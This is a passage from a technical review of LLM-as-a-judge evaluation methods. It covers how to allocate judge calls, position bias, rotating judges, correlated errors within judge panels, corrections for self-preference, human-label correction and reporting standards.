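### Dividing the budget between judges and items

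The next table shows the projected minimum detectable difference for several ways of dividing 120 judge calls per evaluated system. The projections use the variance components implied by Anand's published results, in which nine judges scored answers to MT-Bench questions on a general 0-to-5 rubric.

| Items | Judges | Runs | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 4 | 0.61 |
| 120 | 1 | 1 | 0.52 |
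| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 0.45 |

Repeated runs are the worst use of the calls because they reduce only run-to-run noise, while a new item or judge reduces that noise just as much and reduces other errors too. Repeated runs therefore belong in the pilot, and a single run was the best choice at every budget Anand examined.

With one run and a fixed number of calls, noise and the three-way interaction contribute the same amount however the evaluator divides the calls between items and judges. The total error is smallest when the other two terms, V(model × item)/I and V(model × grader)/G, are equal. This gives a simple rule:

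items / graders = V(model × item) / V(model × grader).

For these MT-Bench components, the ratio is 0.286/0.029, or about ten items per judge. Anand's best allocations are close to this: 30 items and four judges for 120 calls, 60 items and six judges for 360, and 108 items and ten judges for 1,080. As the number of calls increases across these allocations, the minimum detectable difference falls from 0.39 to about 0.29 and then to about 0.21. On the screened items, where judges' interactions are larger relative to the model × item component, the best allocations have about three items per judge.

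The rule counts only judge calls. If each item also requires an expensive agent run, the best design has fewer items and more judges than the rule gives. If the claim is only about the judges in the panel, their interactions are not error.

One judge can sometimes replace two if it grades enough items, but the number of items needed rises quickly as the target generalizability coefficient nears the highest value a single judge can reach. Under MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, two judges on 30 items reach a coefficient of 0.75, and one judge needs 77 items to match them. Reaching 0.78 takes either three judges on 30 items or one judge on 209. One judge cannot reach 0.80 with any number of items.

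Messing's projections for AILuminate also show diminishing returns. Going from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error of the average safety score by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

### Changing the grading protocol

Better grading instructions can improve reliability more than a larger panel can, at no extra cost per call. Anand compared the general rubric with MT-Bench's own protocol on the same 38 systems, 33 questions and eight judges. The single-grader ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

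MT-Bench's protocol has different instructions, a scale from 1 to 10, and GPT-4 reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding questions. Anand changed all of these together, so the comparison can't show which one helped. The reference answers are a plausible cause of the improvement, since official answers greatly improved reliability in Lin's study of examination questions. But if a reference answer is wrong, the judges may agree on the wrong verdict, which would raise reliability but lower accuracy.

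Other changes to a protocol mainly shift severity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges. Changing the rating scale moved the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. When the judges marked answers right or wrong, detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, but accuracy rarely changed. An evaluator should therefore settle the protocol during the pilot and keep it fixed afterwards.

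Another option is to choose items that separate models. For the screened set, Anand had five systems answer 71 candidate items and kept the 38 whose scores differed most between systems. The variance between systems on these items was ten times that on MT-Bench. The model × item component also rose, from 0.286 to 0.474, because such items tend to rank the systems in different orders. The screened items do not represent ordinary use, so a gap between two models on them is weak evidence of the gap a typical user would notice.

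### Pairwise grading and position bias

Pairwise grading had the highest ceiling in Anand's study, at 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1). Leaving out the models from 2023 halved the systems' share of the variance but lowered the ceiling only to between 0.954 and 0.974, depending on presentation order. Small differences are still hard to detect. With one judge, the minimum detectable difference in win rate was 19.1 percentage points for 30 items and 10.1 points for 500.

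Even with unlimited items, Anand's estimate of the interaction implies a minimum of about 9 points for one judge. The interaction estimate is imprecise, and estimates from each order of presentation alone would give minimums of about 5 and 8 points. Anand also collected 53 published improvements in win rate, with a median of 7.0 points. At the benchmarks' full length, 37 of these improvements are below the minimum for one judge and 27 are below the minimum for two.

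Pairwise grading also has to account for the order in which answers appear. Anand's systems gained 8.6 points from appearing first, which is more than the median published improvement. In the panel of Awuni and colleagues, 55.4% of verdicts changed with the order. Random indecision can't explain a rate that high, because if a judge picks answer A with probability p regardless of order, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half.

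Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes a general preference for one position, but requires twice as many judgments. If position decided both verdicts, the pair becomes a tie, and averaging can't recover the judge's opinion of the answers. These ties hide differences in quality as well as favouritism.

Order matters in pointwise grading too if the judge scores several answers in one prompt, because each score can depend on the one before. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) recommends randomly shuffling the answers in each batch and modeling this dependence in the analysis. A Williams square, in which every answer appears equally often in each position and immediately after every other answer, can improve precision further.

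### Rotating the judges

Having every judge grade every answer uses many calls on the same text. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges instead, so that each answer gets one judge and the judges share the work equally. They compare three ways to spend B judge calls per question, with n questions and K judges. The variances below leave out differences between questions, which are the same for all three.

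| Assignment | Variance of a model's average score |
|---|---|
| All K judges grade each answer | (K·V(answers) + V(residual)) / (nB) |
| A random judge grades each answer | (V(answers) + V(offset) + V(residual)) / (nB) |
| Judges rotate | (V(answers) + V(residual)) / (nB) |

V(answers) measures how much a model's repeated answers to one question differ in quality. V(offset) measures how far each judge's average score for the model is from the panel's average. Having every judge grade each answer cancels their offsets but leaves only B/K different answers. Assigning judges at random allows B different answers, but some judges will grade more of them than others. Assigning judges in rotation also allows B different answers, and each judge grades the same number of them, so the offsets cancel.

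For Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, the three components are 0.266, 0.947 and 1.486. With 80 questions and five calls per question, the variance is 0.0070 if all judges grade each answer, 0.0067 with random assignment and 0.0044 with rotation. The comparison leaves out the cost of producing answers, which matters if an answer is a long agent run, because rotation needs five answers per question here and the all-judges design needs one.

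Zhu and colleagues then drew 5,000 samples from their full data for each method and checked how often the top model differed from the full panel's.

| Assignment | Wrong top model, 5 calls per question | Wrong top model, 50 calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% | about 50% |
| Random judge for each answer | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five judges | 27% | 2.5% |
| Rotation | 20% | 0.2% |

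The first row stays near 50% because the GPT and Llama judges rank the wrong model first, and the Qwen judge scores Gemini 3 Flash and its own model equally and so picks the wrong one about half the time. On MindEval, using one judge gave the wrong top model in 20% of samples, and the other three methods never did.

Rotation cancels interaction as well as severity, because Zhu and colleagues estimate the offsets separately for each evaluated model. For GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, the offsets are +0.99 for the Gemini judge, +0.09 for Llama, −0.05 for GPT, −0.23 for Claude and −0.81 for Qwen. The GPT judge's −0.05 is the sum of its severity (−0.66) and its interaction with GPT-5.2 (+0.61). The five offsets sum to zero, so using the judges equally gives the panel's average for GPT-5.2.

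Rotation recovers this panel's opinion, including any bias that all its judges share. A different panel could rank the models differently. The top two models on MT-Bench are only 0.03 points apart, so choosing the "wrong" top model here means departing from the panel's ranking, not necessarily misjudging quality.

The evaluator should shuffle the questions before assigning them to judges, since a regular pattern in the list could otherwise give one judge all the questions of a certain kind. Having the same judge grade every model's answer to a given question also helps, because the judge's strictness on that question then cancels when the evaluator compares models. With 80 questions and five judges, each judge grades each model on 16 questions, which still allows a rough estimate of the interactions.

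### Panels that make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much independent information a panel provides. Nine judges from seven model families decided how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The majority of 100 human annotators supplied the correct label for each item. The effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between judges' errors).

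The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

Kohli's best single judge did about as well as the panel on one data set and better on two others, but an evaluator without human labels wouldn't know which judge that was. Weighting the judges by accuracy or estimated error rates closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

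*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) extended the test to 32 judges from ten providers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. By Kohli's formula, the judges were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes on three data sets. People often disagree about these items, so the study also compared the judges' mix of answers with that of the 100 annotators. On this measure, the panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people. That was at least 94% of the value projected for an unlimited number of similar judges. On a set of possibly toxic comments, a slightly different panel matched only 1.5 people.

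Mixing model families helped little. Panels of nine judges with at most one per family had almost the same diversity of errors as random panels of nine. The most accurate judges tended to make the same mistakes, and replacing one or two of them with weaker judges that made different mistakes helped more, raising a measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly raising accuracy. Li, Yu and Li chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

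Grader-by-model interaction is the part of the scores that judges don't share, and it fell as fast as theory predicts when Anand averaged judges in groups. So the results above don't mean that only two judges count when an evaluator averages interaction away. Adding judges does leave shared errors in place, and if those errors favour one model, a larger panel will make the wrong result look more certain.

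### Remedies for favouritism

Hiding model names is easy, but Ansari and colleagues found that it reduced judges' preference for their own medical answers by only about 8%.

A stronger remedy is to exclude judges related to the evaluated model. In *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), models write questions, answer them and grade one another, but never grade a model from the same vendor. However, each model then faces a different panel, so differences in judge severity no longer cancel when models are compared, as the averages from Zhu and colleagues show.

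| Evaluated model | All five judges | Own judge excluded | Own judge excluded, adjusted for severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.75 | 8.47 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.72 | 8.73 | 8.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.61 | 8.64 | 8.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.86 | 7.65 | 7.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.13 | 6.91 | 6.79 |

Dropping each model's own judge moves Gemini 3 Flash from first place to third, because its own judge is the most lenient on the panel. Fitting model and judge effects together to the remaining 20 cells puts it back in first place. To compare two models, the evaluator can instead use only judges unrelated to either. Gemini 3 Flash is 0.16 points above GPT-5.2 in the combined scores from the Claude, Llama and Qwen judges.

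Excluding judges' scores for related models does not correct for a judge that favours an unrelated model, perhaps because that model was trained on the judge's answers. Self-preference explained less than 5% of the grader-by-model interaction in Anand's data, so most of the interaction would remain.

Another option is to keep all the judges but give each family equal weight. Awuni and colleagues found that other weightings changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel. Balance works best when every evaluated model has one judge from its own family and all judges favour their own families equally. With four judges and the average family preference of 6.7 points, a model with a judge from its own family gains about 1.7 points over a model without one. For comparison, the median gap between neighbours in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard was 1.09 points.

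Subtracting all the estimated grader-by-model interactions from a complete table leaves every model's average unchanged. To change the ranking, the analyst has to assume that only some of the interaction is bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, fits a logistic regression with an effect for each judge, an effect for each evaluated model, and one shared term for when a judge grades a model from its own family. The judges were modestly more lenient towards models from their own families, and the model effects serve as scores with that leniency removed.

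A shared term corrects every judge by the same amount in log-odds, but *Play Favorites* found that some judges overrated their own outputs and one underrated them. The correction would therefore be too small for some judges and in the wrong direction for others. Separate terms for each judge avoid this but need more data. Without reference scores, they may also remove score differences that arise because a judge understands its own model's answers better.

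Human labels are the only one of these remedies that can also correct a bias all the judges share. Under prediction-powered inference, one of the methods that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares, an LLM judge scores all the outputs and people score a random sample of them. The corrected score is

judge's average over all outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) over the sample.

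The evaluator has to make this correction separately for each model. Suppose a judge passes 80% of model A's outputs and 70% of model B's, and the samples show that it overrates A by 6 points and B by 2. The corrected rates are 74% and 68%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. Subtracting the average error of 4 points from both would correct for severity but leave the gap at 10.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the corrected estimate is unbiased relative to the human labels even if the judge is poor. But a poor judge's errors vary more, so the evaluator needs more human labels to estimate their average with the same precision. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a way to calculate how many human and LLM ratings a study needs, given how well one predicts the other.

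Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the evaluated model, correcting the judge's scores with human labels can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. Human graders also have their own preferences, so several people should label each model's outputs. If one person labels the whole sample, that person's grader-by-model interactions carry over into the corrected scores.

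### What to disclose

Many of the 227 papers in Anand's survey left out basic facts about the grading.

| Information | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge | 91% |
| Number of items | 70% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 46% |
| Exact version of the judge | 39% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 20% |
| Control of presentation order | 16% |

The share of papers that give an exact version depends on what counts as exact. In a check of 30 papers, a human coder applied a looser standard than the automated coder and found a version in 73% of them, while the automated coder found one in 53%.

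The most useful addition to a published evaluation would be the average score for each pair of model and grader, with the number of items in each average. Readers could then calculate grader severity and interaction themselves, leave out a grader they distrust, or check whether the result depends on graders related to the model being scored. Releasing the individual scores would also let them estimate noise and fit ordinal models.

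A report should also state whether its conclusions cover only the judges on the panel or others like them, and give the minimum detectable difference on that basis. Other researchers need the full grading prompt, the scale, any reference answers and the rule that assigned judges to items. They also need to know about any failed replies or excluded judges, and whether the service stored responses. If people checked some of the scores, the report should give their agreement with the judge separately for each model.

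Evaluators should also report how many configurations they tried. Messing simulated a developer who submits 27 variants of a model to a leaderboard based on Chatbot Arena data and publishes only the best result. With one judge and one prompt, the expected gain from chance alone was 56 points on the leaderboard's Elo scale. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced it to 32 points.
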